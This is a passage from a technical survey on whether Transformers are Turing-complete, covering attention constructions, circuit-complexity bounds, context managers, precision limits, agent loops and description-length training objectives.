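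The simulation can take about a million tokens for one step of a Turing machine whose tape has a million squares. Li and Wang's sequel reduces this number by splitting the tape among several queues. They treat each tape as two stacks, as Siegelmann and Sontag did, and store each stack in levels whose sizes grow by a constant ratio. New symbols go into the smallest level, and when a level is full, half of its contents move to the next. Moving symbols between large levels takes many tokens but happens rarely, so each level adds about the same average number of tokens per step.

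Simulating one step of a machine with $k$ tapes and $s$ squares takes on the order of $s^{6k/K}$ tokens, where $K$ is the number of attention heads in the whole network. With two tapes, a million squares and 72 heads (for example, six layers of twelve), the exponent is 12/72 = 1/6, so one step takes about ten tokens, times a constant, instead of up to a million. Each head looks back a fixed distance of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to a million, so the network doesn't have to compare each new token with the whole window.

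### From hard attention to softmax

Li and Wang's decoders still use hard attention. Brösamle and Eckstein wanted a construction that works with softmax attention and ordinary rounding, so they designed a hard-attention decoder whose residual stream entries are always −1, 0 or 1, then replaced the hard attention with softmax attention.

Their decoder writes positions in binary, with −1 in place of 0 and the lowest bit first. With four bits, position 11 is (1, 1, −1, 1) and position 10 is (−1, 1, −1, 1). The dot product of a code with itself is the number of bits, here 4. Each bit where two codes differ lowers their dot product by 2, so every wrong position scores at least 2 less than the right one, however long the context is.

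To find the latest token that wrote on a given square, the decoder does a binary search over the context, halving the range in each layer by checking whether the later half contains a match. It also has to work out where the tape head is. Every $r$ steps, where $r$ is the number of bits in a position, it writes the head's position in binary, and between these blocks it adds up the moves one layer at a time. In total, it needs $8 + \tfrac52 r$ layers, which is 58 for a context of a million tokens and 83 for a billion.

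The next step is to bound the error from softmax attention. Let $\beta$ be the gap between the highest score and the next-highest different score, and let $n$ now be the number of tokens. Each lower-scoring position gets at most $e^{-\beta}$ times the weight of a top position, so together they get at most $ne^{-\beta}$. The top positions lose the same total. Adding up the differences in weight over all positions gives

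$$\lVert \text{softmax} - \text{hardmax} \rVert_1 \le 2n\,e^{-\beta}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 10$, the bound is $2{,}000 \times 0.0000454 \approx 0.09$. With $\beta = 20$, it is about 0.000004. Multiplying the query and key matrices by $c$ multiplies every score by $c^2$, so a moderate $c$ is enough. To keep the same error in a context ten times longer, $\beta$ only has to rise by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

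A small error can still grow from layer to layer, and no choice of $c$ removes the error that comes from rounding the attention weights themselves. If three positions share the weight, each should get 1/3, which no binary floating-point format can store exactly. Brösamle and Eckstein repair this with an extra MLP after each attention operation. With $z^+ = \max(0, z)$, it adds to each entry $x$ the quantity

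$$f(x) = (-x)^+ - x^+ + 2\big(x-\tfrac14\big)^+ - 2\big(x-\tfrac34\big)^+ - 2\big(-x-\tfrac14\big)^+ + 2\big(-x-\tfrac34\big)^+ .$$

If $x = 0.9$, then $f(x) = -0.9 + 1.3 - 0.3 = 0.1$, and the sum $x + f(x)$ is 1. If $x = 0.2$, then $f(x) = -0.2$, and the sum is 0. Every entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 returns to exactly that value, so the next layer starts without error. The repair uses six hidden units per entry and doubles the number of layers. It would be impractical in the earlier constructions because their entries take more distinct values as the context grows, and the MLP would need units for all of them.

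After rounding but before the repair, an entry is off by at most $12ne^{-\beta} + 2^{1-b}$, where $b$ is the number of fraction bits in an attention weight. Each term is at most 1/8 if $b \ge 4$ and $\beta \ge \ln(96n)$. For 1,000 tokens, this requires a gap of at least 11.5. The gap of 10 in the example above is therefore slightly too small for the guarantee, and 20 is more than enough.

Brösamle and Eckstein applied these formulas to a network the size of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and heads of size 128. With rounded attention weights, it could run a Turing machine for at least about 8,000 steps in a context of 65,536 tokens. With exact attention weights, the layers wouldn't have to double, and it could run for about half a billion steps. The machine has to be small, because one with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states already has $49 \times 10^3 = 49{,}000$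 transitions, which almost fills the MLP's 49,152 hidden units. Rounding in bfloat16 would not become a problem until the context reached about $10^{38}$ tokens.

Most current language models use rotary encodings, and few use binary position embeddings. Rotary encodings rotate the queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. Brösamle and Eckstein show that $r + 1$ additional layers can recover the binary position from these rotations, which requires slightly more precision.

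### Summaries

The decoders that keep a complete record of a run need a context as long as the run. Brösamle and Eckstein's second construction avoids this with summarised chain of thought. After some steps, the decoder writes out the machine's current tape contents, state and head positions. The system around the network then clears the context and restarts the decoder from this summary alone. The summary determines everything the machine does next, so the decoder can continue the simulation without the earlier record.

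The interval between summaries affects both the total number of tokens and the length of the context. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps on a thousand squares, and each summary takes about a thousand tokens. A summary every 1,000 steps adds a million tokens, which only doubles the total, and keeps the context to a few thousand tokens. A summary every 10 steps would add 100 million tokens, while one every 100,000 steps would let the context grow to more than 100,000 tokens. The decoder therefore runs for a number of steps proportional to the length of the last summary before writing the next one. In the exact construction, no segment has more than $8(\hat s + 3)$ tokens.

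Summaries also reduce computation. An attention head compares each new token with every token in the context. In this example, that takes about 500 billion comparisons with a complete record but only a few billion with summaries. The size of the network depends on $\hat s$ and not on $\hat t$, so the same network can run for a million steps or a billion if the machine stays within its space limit.

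PENCIL already showed that erasing old steps makes the context scale with space instead of time, but it used hard attention and precision that grows as $\log \hat s$. Li and Wang's queue also has a context as long as the tape, and it needs no outside help except the sliding window. However, its window is always the full length $\hat s$, even for easy inputs, and it writes more tokens per step. The summarising decoder needs only a context proportional to the space the current input requires.

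### Fixed depth and no written steps

Merrill and colleagues proved that, without additional layers or written steps, a Transformer whose vectors hold only about $\log n$ bits can't compute anything outside TC⁰. TC⁰ circuits use threshold gates, which check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are 1.

Fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute parity if they have threshold gates. For the string 1011, four gates check whether there are at least one, two, three and four 1s. They output 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the alternating sum $1 - 1 + 1 - 0 = 1$ shows that the count is odd. Without threshold gates, these circuits form the smaller class AC⁰, which does not contain parity. Mohri's *Rational Transductors* gives AC⁰ as the upper bound for hard attention and TC⁰ as the upper bound for softmax attention. The AC⁰ bound applies only to hard attention that selects a single position, because hard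 attention that averages over ties can count and so can go beyond AC⁰.

Some problems are provably outside TC⁰ if one algorithm generates the circuits for every length. A Turing machine can evaluate such circuits using a number of work squares proportional to $\log n$, and by the space hierarchy theorem, polynomial space is enough to solve some problems that logarithmic space cannot. One is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula, which contains phrases like "for every $x$ there is a $y$", is true. No fixed-depth Transformer of this kind can solve it at every length without writing steps, but Li and Wang's one-layer decoder can, with a window of polynomial length and enough time. This proof that written steps add power needs no unproved assumption.

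For easier problems, the answer is less certain. NC¹ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the number of levels grows as $\log n$. It contains all of TC⁰. Evaluating a Boolean formula such as $(1 \land 0) \lor \neg 0$ is among its hardest problems, and Mohri uses it as an example of what standard Transformers lack. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. The lower bound behind VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity gives as $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, does not settle the question, because it applies to circuits of additions and multiplications instead of threshold gates. So it is only a conjecture that a fixed-depth Transformer can't evaluate Boolean formulas of every length.

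The known lower bounds for threshold circuits are weak. A circuit with $d$ levels needs roughly $n^{1 + c^{-d}}$ wires to compute the parity of $n$ inputs, with $c \approx 2.41$. For a million inputs and ten levels, that is only about 0.2% more than one wire per input. Proving a bound of this form for an NC¹-complete problem, for every constant $c > 1$, would separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

Depth that grows slowly with input length may be enough to get past the ceiling. Brösamle and Eckstein also prove that a Transformer with one head per layer and a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ can run any finite automaton on strings of up to $n$ symbols, without writing out intermediate steps. The method treats each symbol as a function from states to states. For parity, a 0 keeps the state and a 1 switches it. The network repeatedly combines neighbouring functions in pairs, so 1,024 symbols take ten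 rounds. The compiled encoder of Shaw and colleagues would need more than 1,024 layers for that string. Some automata, including one that tracks the order of five objects as they change places, are as hard as anything in NC¹.

Such shortcuts probably don't exist for every computation. If Transformers of logarithmic depth and polynomial size could solve every problem that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time, P would equal NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt this, but nobody has ruled it out.

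## Whether one fixed Transformer can be universal

Li and Wang's decoder has the same weights and the same precision for every input, but its context window must be as long as the tape it simulates. Researchers disagree about whether a network whose window grows in this way is still one Transformer. A deployed language model has a fixed window, and its text can become longer than that.

### Scaling families and fixed systems

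Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of Turing-completeness for Transformers do not show that any single Transformer is Turing-complete. Under the strict definition they use, one system must handle inputs of every length. A deployed Transformer has fixed weights, a window of $N$ tokens and fixed precision. If a proof lets the window or the precision grow with the input, they say, it applies to a *scaling family* of different Transformers, none of which handles every length.

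Cui and colleagues compare scaling families of Transformers to Boolean circuits, which have a fixed number of inputs. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine decides a language in $T(n)$ steps, then for each $n$ there is a circuit with about $T(n)^2$ gates that decides it for inputs of length $n$. This bounds the size of the circuits but does not make any one circuit universal. They think that scaling-family theorems are valuable in the same way, as statements about resources.

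Their survey covers fourteen constructions. The context window grows with the input in all of them, and in most it must also hold everything the network has generated so far. Only two, including Li and Wang's, keep the precision constant.

Their argument builds on one in *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), a blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, revised in October 2024, but the two differ on a central point. In the first version, Akhlaghpour argued that a finite-state machine can simulate any Transformer because the window is limited. Akhlaghpour later withdrew this claim, since nothing in the architecture sets a maximum length, and also accepts precision that grows as long as it stays finite. The objection in the revised post is that many proofs change essential properties of the Transformer. Akhlaghpour reviews sixteen papers there and concludes that five make false claims of Turing-completeness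 and eight describe models that are Turing-complete but work in critically different ways from a Transformer.

### How the context manager determines the power

Text that exceeds the window needs a rule for what the network sees next. Cui and colleagues therefore define a *fixed system* as a triple $(T, D, C)$. $T$ is a Transformer with a window of $N$ tokens, $D$ is a decoding rule that picks a token from its output distribution, and $C$ is a context manager. The manager keeps a string $r$ of any length. In each step it selects a window $w$ from the string, the network produces a token $y$, and the manager updates the string:

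$$w = C_w(r), \qquad y = D(T(w)), \qquad r \leftarrow C_r(y, r).$$

A manager that could run Python programs would make the system Turing-complete no matter what the Transformer did. Cui and colleagues therefore allow only simple managers, which can move a few tokens at a time and store a fixed amount of information besides the string.

One common manager fills the window with text, has the network write a short summary, and replaces the text with that summary before reading on. The system's only memory is the window. A window of fixed length has finitely many possible contents, so the system is no more powerful than a finite automaton and cannot recognise palindromes of every length.

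A large model reaches the limit only on long inputs. A summary of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 15,600 bits. Recognising palindromes requires a different memory for each possible first half, so this summary is too small for a first half of 20,000 bits. Brösamle and Eckstein's summarising decoder avoids the limit because its summaries and network grow with the tape.

Another manager gives the network the first $N$ tokens of the string, adds the new token at the end and deletes the first token. The string stays as long as the input, so a Turing machine can imitate the system in linear space, using a number of squares proportional to the input's length. Conversely, systems of this kind can imitate any Turing machine that runs in linear space, even when the window holds only two tokens.

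Parity shows how two tokens can be enough. Let the string be the input followed by a marker E, for "even so far". The network sees two tokens and follows these rules:

- If the first is a bit and the second is a marker, write the marker, switching between E and O if the bit is 1.
- If the first is a bit and the second is not a marker, copy the bit.
- If the first is a marker, write x.
- If the first is x, write x, unless the second is a marker. In that case the marker is the answer, and the system halts.

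For the input 1011, the string after each complete pass is:

| Passes completed | String |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 1 E |
| 1 | 1 0 1 O x |
| 2 | 1 0 E x x |
| 3 | 1 E x x x |

In the fourth pass the marker absorbs the first bit and becomes O, and the system halts with the answer "odd" after 20 steps. The string stays five tokens long throughout. A finite automaton could also compute parity, but a linear-space machine can do much more, such as recognise palindromes.

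Cui and colleagues also show that a decoder can implement any such table of rules for pairs of tokens. Their network has one layer, two softmax attention heads and no position embeddings. One head favours tokens that match the newest one, and the other favours tokens that differ from it. If the tokens are $a$ and then $b$, the two heads return

$$0.73\,a + 0.27\,b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.27\,a + 0.73\,b.$$

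The MLP solves these two equations for $a$ and $b$ and looks up the answer. Constant precision is enough, though the network has no layer normalisation.

If the manager lets the network append two tokens while deleting only one, the string can grow, which removes the space limit. Such systems can simulate every Turing machine. The following table gives the results for a fixed Transformer.

| Context manager | Storage | Power |
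|---|---|---|
| Summarises | the window | at most a finite automaton |
| Appends one token, deletes one | a string as long as the input | a linear-space Turing machine |
| Appends up to two tokens, deletes one | a string that can grow | any Turing machine |
| Reads and writes external memory | unlimited | any Turing machine |

Coding agents often summarise their context, but they also save files, so the first row does not describe them.

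### Public and untrained models in the loop

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a manager of the third kind to prove that a public language model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, can run any program. The loop imitates a *Lag system*, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. In each step, a Lag system reads the first two symbols of a string, appends one or two symbols according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol.

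A universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols can be compiled into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, all but 14 of which append a single symbol. Each step depends only on a window of two symbols, so a model that applies all 1,857 rules correctly will carry out every run correctly. A finite test can therefore establish a claim about infinitely many inputs, provided that the model always gives the same output for the same window.

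The system prompt contains all the rules, and a pair of tokens stands for each symbol. An automated search used the rules the model got wrong to revise the prompt until the model applied every rule correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds to make the output deterministic.

They then repeated the proof for untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a separate encoder and decoder to translate between the Lag system's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. They tried attention networks, recurrent networks and a third architecture, with 30 random starts each. With vectors of 64 numbers, training produced a translation in every run that made the frozen network apply all 1,857 rules.

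Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not create its ability to compute. The proof meets Cui and colleagues' standard because the network and its window stay fixed while the string grows outside them. However, the universality comes mostly from the loop rather than the language model. A printed table of 1,857 lines would also meet that standard, and in the untrained networks the encoder and decoder learned the rules. Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that failures on reasoning tasks cannot show inherent computational limits in language models. That is true of a model inside this loop with a suitable prompt, but not of one that must answer within a single window.

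### Storage and rules

A Turing machine also needs unlimited storage, and it remains the same machine however much tape it uses. A laptop with fixed memory is strictly a finite-state machine, but people regard it as a universal computer because its owner could add memory without changing the processor.

On this view, the context window is a Transformer's tape, and lengthening the window doesn't make a new Transformer, just as lengthening the tape doesn't make a new Turing machine. Cui and colleagues' fixed systems also depend on unlimited storage, since the string $r$ can have any length, but they keep $r$ in the manager instead of the window.

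This choice makes little difference for Li and Wang's decoder, because its next token depends only on the oldest and newest tokens in the window. If a manager held the whole queue and passed on just those two tokens, a network with a window of two could do the same computation. Li and Wang also point out that the window must grow to some extent, because a Transformer cannot read all of an input longer than its window.

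Growing precision is harder to defend because it makes every number inside the network wider, which is more like giving a Turing machine a larger alphabet for longer inputs. The defence is that the extra bits are mostly addresses, and that the standard computer models for analysing algorithms also let the word length grow with the logarithm of the memory. This is reasonable for a theory of algorithms, but it does not describe a deployed network, whose number format stays the same however long the text is.

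### A sliding window without position embeddings

Li and Wang's decoder needs a space limit set before the run starts. Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, remove this requirement. Their decoder has no position embeddings, and its window can grow during the run. Each token carries a bit that determines whether the oldest token leaves the window.

Without position embeddings, each step depends only on the newest token and on how many tokens of each kind the window contains. The decoder can still simulate a Post machine, the queue-based machine that Li and Wang used, because it can determine which token has just left the window without using the order of the rest. Suppose the queue is a, b, b, a, c. The counts of a, b and c are 2, 2 and 1, and the decoder stores whether each is even or odd. After the first symbol leaves, the counts are 1, 2 and 1. Only the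 parity of a has changed, so the missing symbol is an a. The decoder then applies the Post machine's rule for a and records its new state in the next token.

The network computes counts using uniform attention, which returns each symbol's share of the window. A special marker token occurs once, so its share is one divided by the window length, and dividing the other shares by it gives the counts. Because the precision grows with the logarithm of the window length, this is still a scaling family by Cui and colleagues' standard, although the vocabulary and the number of parameters are constant.

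The step from counts to parities is a weak point in the proof. Li and colleagues assign it to a ReLU MLP, but an MLP of fixed size has too few linear pieces to switch between "even" and "odd" at every whole number up to an arbitrary limit. In exact arithmetic, the step therefore needs either an MLP that grows with the window or an additional operation. They mention wrap-around arithmetic, which would also keep the precision bounded, but leave this implementation open. Their proof that machines with access to these parities are Turing-complete does not depend on how the parities are computed.

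### Fixed precision and repeated text

Qiao and colleagues considered a single decoder that keeps its whole input and everything it writes in its context, however long that becomes. They proved that no such network with fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. The networks use rotary position encodings and numbers with $q$ decimal places. A number above $10^q$ becomes infinite, and dividing a finite number by infinity gives 0.

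Take the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, each of which adds another copy of "+1". Because of rounding, the rotary encoding repeats after some number $C$ of positions. Compare a very long sum with one that has $C$ fewer copies. Every additional token in the longer sum has many counterparts in the shorter one with the same vector and the same relative position code. In the softmax, the exponential of such a token's score can round to one of two things:

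- It can round to 0. The additional tokens then have no effect.
- It can round to at least $10^{-q}$. More than $10^{2q}$ tokens have the same value, so the denominator exceeds $10^q$ and becomes infinite, and every attention weight becomes 0 in both sums.

Either way, the attention output at the last position is the same for both sums. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so the next token is the same too. It applies again after each new token, so the network writes the same text for both sums, and at least one answer is wrong.

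Qiao and colleagues' theorem concerns functions with a different output for every number of copies, but the proof implies more generally that the network's answer must eventually repeat with period $C$ as the number of copies grows. The network therefore also cannot recognise strings of a's of prime length, because the primes do not follow a repeating pattern.

The details depend on the rule for overflow. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, a running sum of ones stops growing at 16,777,216 instead of becoming infinite, but further copies still have no effect on it. The result also does not contradict Li and Wang's theorem, because their decoder uses hard attention and changes its position formula with the window length.

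### One token among many

Qiao and colleagues also proved limits for networks with unlimited precision. In a fixed network with softmax attention and rotary encodings, there is some number $S$ such that every attention score lies between $-S$ and $S$, whatever the input. At the $n$-th position, the weight on any one token is then at most

$$\frac{e^{S}}{n\,e^{-S}} = \frac{e^{2S}}{n}.$$

Changing one token early in the text therefore changes the first layer's output at position $n$ by at most a constant times $1/n$. The second layer averages the small changes at all the positions in between. If the first layer changes position $j$ by $1/j$, uniform attention over 1,000 positions changes by $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{1000})/1000 \approx 0.0075$, instead of 0.001. Each further layer can add another logarithmic factor, so in a network with $L$ layers the output changes by at most

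$$C_{\mathcal F}\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C_{\mathcal F}$ depends on the network but not on the text. Qiao and colleagues constructed networks that reach this bound up to a constant factor.

In many tasks, such as parity and arithmetic, changing a single symbol can change the answer however long the input is. Suppose a network solves such a task and always gives the chosen token a logit at least $c$ higher than any other. If two long inputs differ in one early symbol and have different answers, the network's outputs must diverge at some token. Before that token, the network has written the same text for both inputs, so the two contexts differ in only one symbol and their logits are almost equal. But the top token must change with a margin of $c$, which is impossible for long enough inputs. So no fixed margin works for all input lengths. Writing intermediate steps doesn't help,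 because the steps are identical until the outputs diverge.

Jiang and colleagues' proof that softmax decoders are Turing-complete does not conflict with this, because their decoders violate the assumptions. For strings in general, the decoders multiply the attention scores by $\log n$, so no fixed $S$ bounds the scores. If one marked token among 1,000 scores 2 higher than the rest, it gets a weight of 0.007. If the gap is $2\ln n$, it gets about 0.999, and its weight approaches 1 as the text grows. Their simpler decoders, which only count, don't scale the scores, but their MLP units jump from 0 to 1 and can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' parity network isn't subject to the bound because its position encodings grow with the position.

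Deployed networks have fixed weights and usually normalise their vectors, so bounded scores are a realistic assumption. However, the constant $e^{2S}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$ when $S = 20$, and the bound on a single attention weight is trivial until the text has more tokens than that. The theorem rules out universality in the strict sense, but does not set a practical limit on context length.

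If no margin is required, the network only has to rank the right token first, and the argument no longer rules it out. Qiao and colleagues proved that training finds such a network with probability zero under two main conditions. The trained weights must have a continuous probability distribution, and, for tasks like parity, the number of acceptable chains of thought must grow more slowly than roughly the square root of the input length.

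The proof uses the biases, the constants that the last layer adds to the logits. If two almost identical contexts need different next tokens, the difference between those tokens' biases must lie in a very narrow interval. As inputs get longer, these intervals shrink faster than the number of acceptable pairs of chains grows, so the total probability of landing in one of them falls to zero. The condition on chains of thought suits steps written in a fixed format better than free prose, where the number of ways to word a solution can grow exponentially. A continuous distribution of weights is also an idealisation, because computers store them from a finite set of numbers. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether their infinite-precision networks are Turing-complete without such conditions.

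### Agents

Qiao and colleagues then put a fixed-precision Transformer into a loop with a memory. One module decides whether to stop, and another carries out the next operation. The same Transformer can serve as both modules. Simple tools read the relevant part of the memory, write back the result and extract the final answer. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind computes the same function at every input length. It uses one cycle per step of the machine, and the size and precision of its networks depend on the machine but not on the input.

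The tools may take time proportional to the length of the memory, so they are more powerful than Cui and colleagues' simple managers. Such tools could in principle execute the steps of a universal machine, with the Transformer supplying only the program. Qiao and colleagues' construction does not do this. It uses the same tools for every Turing machine and puts the machine's transition function in the Transformer.

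They also compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of 1 to 30 operations. The single model had to answer in one reply, in which it could write out its reasoning. In the agent, one call to the model chose the next operation and another calculated it, while the tools only copied numbers in and out of the expression. At 30 operations, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air.

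Across all expression lengths, GLM4.5-air got 72.9% right alone and 83.4% as an agent. Its mathematical mistakes fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as badly formatted or truncated output rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions the agent sometimes did worse than the single model, because each extra call is another chance to make an error.

Thirty operations are far too few to test theorems about unbounded length. The experiment supports the more modest claim that small language models make fewer mistakes in long calculations when a program keeps track of the intermediate results.

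## Universality and the shortest description of data

Shaw and colleagues proved their encoder theorem as a step towards a better training objective. The usual objective depends only on how well a network predicts its training labels. They wanted one that also penalizes the network's complexity, with a smaller penalty for any regularity that a program can express. Program length measures complexity in this way, but it applies to Transformers only if, for every program, some Transformer can compute the same thing.

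### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. For a universal prefix machine $T$,

$$K_T(f) = \min\{\,|z| : f_T^z(x) = f(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\}.$$

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million repetitions of 01 using a loop and the number 1,000,000. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) notes that most strings have no such short program. No halting program is the beginning of another, so at most $2^m$ halting programs have $m$ bits or fewer. Therefore, among strings of any given length, at most one in 1,024 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

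The choice of machine changes $K(f)$ by at most a constant. If an interpreter for machine $T_2$ takes 5,000 bits on machine $T_1$, then $K_{T_1}(f) \le K_{T_2}(f) + 5{,}000$ for every $f$. Because of this result, called the invariance theorem, people write $K(f)$ without naming a machine.

### Paying for the model and the labels

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the inputs $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$. In a two-part code she first sends a model $h$, then the labels, encoded with the help of the model's predictions. An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an event of probability $p$, so the total is

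$$L(Y \mid X; h) = -\log_2 \alpha(h) - \sum_{i} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i; h).$$

Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, which is a distribution over models. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimizes the total length of the model's description and the data's description given that model.

A uniform model encodes 1,000 binary labels in 1,000 bits, one per label, plus a few bits to specify the model. If a 40-bit program instead gets every label right, with a logit of 10 for the correct label and 0 for the other, each label takes $\log_2(1 + e^{-10}) \approx 0.000065$ bits. All 1,000 labels take about 0.07 bits, so the total is about 40.07 bits.

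Now suppose the program is wrong on 100 of the labels. Each mistake takes about 14.4 bits to encode, so the labels take 1,443 bits, more than under the uniform model. With a logit of 11/5 instead of 10, they take 469 bits. The best program therefore has to encode how reliable the rule is as well as the rule itself.

### A prior that competes with every other

The result depends on the prior, which Alice and Bob could choose in many ways. Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if its minimum exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, which may depend on the other code but not on the data.

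Their universal code uses programs as models and gives a program $z$ the prior $2^{-|z|}$. To compare it with a rival code $M$, take a model to which $M$ gives the prior $2^{-k}$. Write a decoder for $M$'s models as a program of $c_M$ bits, and put a $k$-bit codeword for the chosen model after it. Together they form a program for the same function, with length $k + c_M$. The function is the same, so the labels cost the same, and

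$$C(Y \mid X) = \min_{f}\big[K(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f)\big] \le \min_h L_M(Y \mid X; h) + c_M .$$

This argument requires a model class $M$ that can run every program and a computable procedure that turns $M$'s models into functions. The formal definition omits the second requirement, but every neural network satisfies it.

### The code for Transformers

A finite Transformer can't run every program, so its code can't be universal. Shaw and colleagues instead call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, for every resource bound $R$, the minimum is at most a constant above

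$$C_{T,R}(Y \mid X) = \min_f \big[K_{T,R}(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f)\big],$$

where $K_{T,R}(f)$ counts only programs that halt within $R$ on every input.

The encoder theorem makes such a family easy to construct. The prior assigns probability $2^{-|z|}$ to the compiled weights for program $z$ and 0 to all other weights. For the toy machine with programs 0, 10 and 11, the parity network gets probability 1/2 and the two constant networks get 1/4 each. The compiled network returns exactly the program's logits, so encoding the labels takes the same number of bits as under the program. The shortest description of $f$ has $K_{T,R}(f)$ bits, so the minimum total code length equals $C_{T,R}(Y \mid X)$.

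This prior would be useless for training because nearly every setting of the weights has probability 0. Its description length is then infinite, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow.

### An objective for gradient descent

To get a usable objective, Shaw and colleagues turned to variational codes, in which Alice sends a distribution $\beta$ over weights instead of one setting. The cost is

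$$\text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)\big].$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far $\beta$ departs from the prior. A weight whose value doesn't matter can keep its prior distribution, and then it adds nothing to this term.

The prior's shape matters because each program bit is the sign of one weight. If the prior for that weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the mean of $\beta$ is $k$ standard deviations from zero, encoding the weight takes at least $\tfrac12\log_2(1+k^2)$ bits. With $k = 4$, the sign is wrong about three times in 100,000, and each program bit takes at least 2.04 bits to encode. A prior with two narrow peaks of equal probability, at −1 and +1, reduces this to 1 bit.

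The training objective therefore uses Gaussian mixtures, which can have several peaks, and adjusts the peaks during training. Shaw and colleagues proved that these codes are also asymptotically optimal. For a program $z$, the costs are:

- The first $|z|$ prompt tokens each have one weight that stores a program bit, and each costs 1 bit.
- The corresponding weights of the other $R_s - |z|$ tokens keep the prior's even split between −1 and +1. They cost nothing, and their random values do no harm because the machine never reads them.
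- Each remaining column of the prompt embeddings holds one repeated number. The prior can put all its probability there, so these columns cost nothing.
- All layers share the other weights, so their number doesn't depend on $R$, and they cost a constant. The description of the prior also costs a constant.

The total is $|z|$ plus a constant, however large $R$ is. Shaw and colleagues say that a prior with one wide peak would formally be enough for the shared weights. That is true only if those weights tolerate a fixed amount of noise, because the number of bits needed to specify a weight exactly under a wide Gaussian has no limit. A prior with narrow peaks at the few values that the compiled weights take avoids this problem.

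A variational code can also be shorter than a two-part code. If two 40-bit programs fit the labels equally well, a two-part code uses 40 bits to specify one of them, but a variational code that splits its probability evenly between them uses 39. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that two-part codes are generally suboptimal among universal codes, and that using them for neural networks also requires choosing how finely to round the weights.

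### What each ingredient saves

Shaw and colleagues also analysed simpler two-part codes that do not reach the ideal length $|z|$. The best of them combines quantisation, which restricts weights to a few values; an adaptive prefix, which uses only as many prompt tokens as the program needs; and layer sharing, which gives all layers the same weights. The table shows the effect of removing each of these in turn. The last column gives an example for a 1,000-bit program, with $R_s$ and $R_t$ both one million, 16 bits per unquantised weight and 10,000 weights per layer, leaving out constants.

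| Quantisation | Adaptive prefix | Layer sharing | Bound on the model's description | Example, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | $\lvert z\rvert + \log R_s$ | 1,020 |
| no | yes | yes | $O(\lvert z\rvert) + \log R_s$ | 16,020 |
| no | no | yes | $O(R_s)$ | 16 million |
| no | no | no | $O(R_s) + O(R_t)$ | 160 billion |

The term $\log R_s$ accounts for telling Bob how long the program is. Without quantisation, each program bit takes as many bits to describe as a whole weight. Without an adaptive prefix, Alice must also send the unused prompt tokens, and without layer sharing she must send every layer separately. Using the code in the top row resembles searching for a good prompt over a fixed vocabulary. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a similar bound might hold for prompts to pretrained decoders, but they proved their bound only for their encoder.

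If the program is in the MLP, the construction needs on the order of $|z|^2$ weights (about a million for 1,000 bits), and the bound becomes $O(|z|^2) + \log R_s$.

### Weight norms and weight volumes

Musat's way of storing a program, in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, is much cheaper. A program of a million bits needs only about 50,000 non-zero weights. Conversely, one can describe any network with $N$ non-zero weights by listing their positions at about $\log_2 N$ bits each. For looped Transformers whose weights are multiples of $\delta$, the two directions together give

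$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. With $p = 2$, the left side is the quantity that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps small. Musat concludes that with a suitable penalty, the best possible network compresses data about as well as the best two-part code.

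This guarantee is weaker than a bound with an additive constant, since an error of 1% on a million-bit program is 10,000 bits. It also covers only the best network, and Musat found that random weights do not readily reproduce the prior $2^{-K(f)}$. As a network with independent, identically distributed weights grows, either the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit and networks with small norms become vanishingly rare, or that number stays finite and almost no network ever produces any output.

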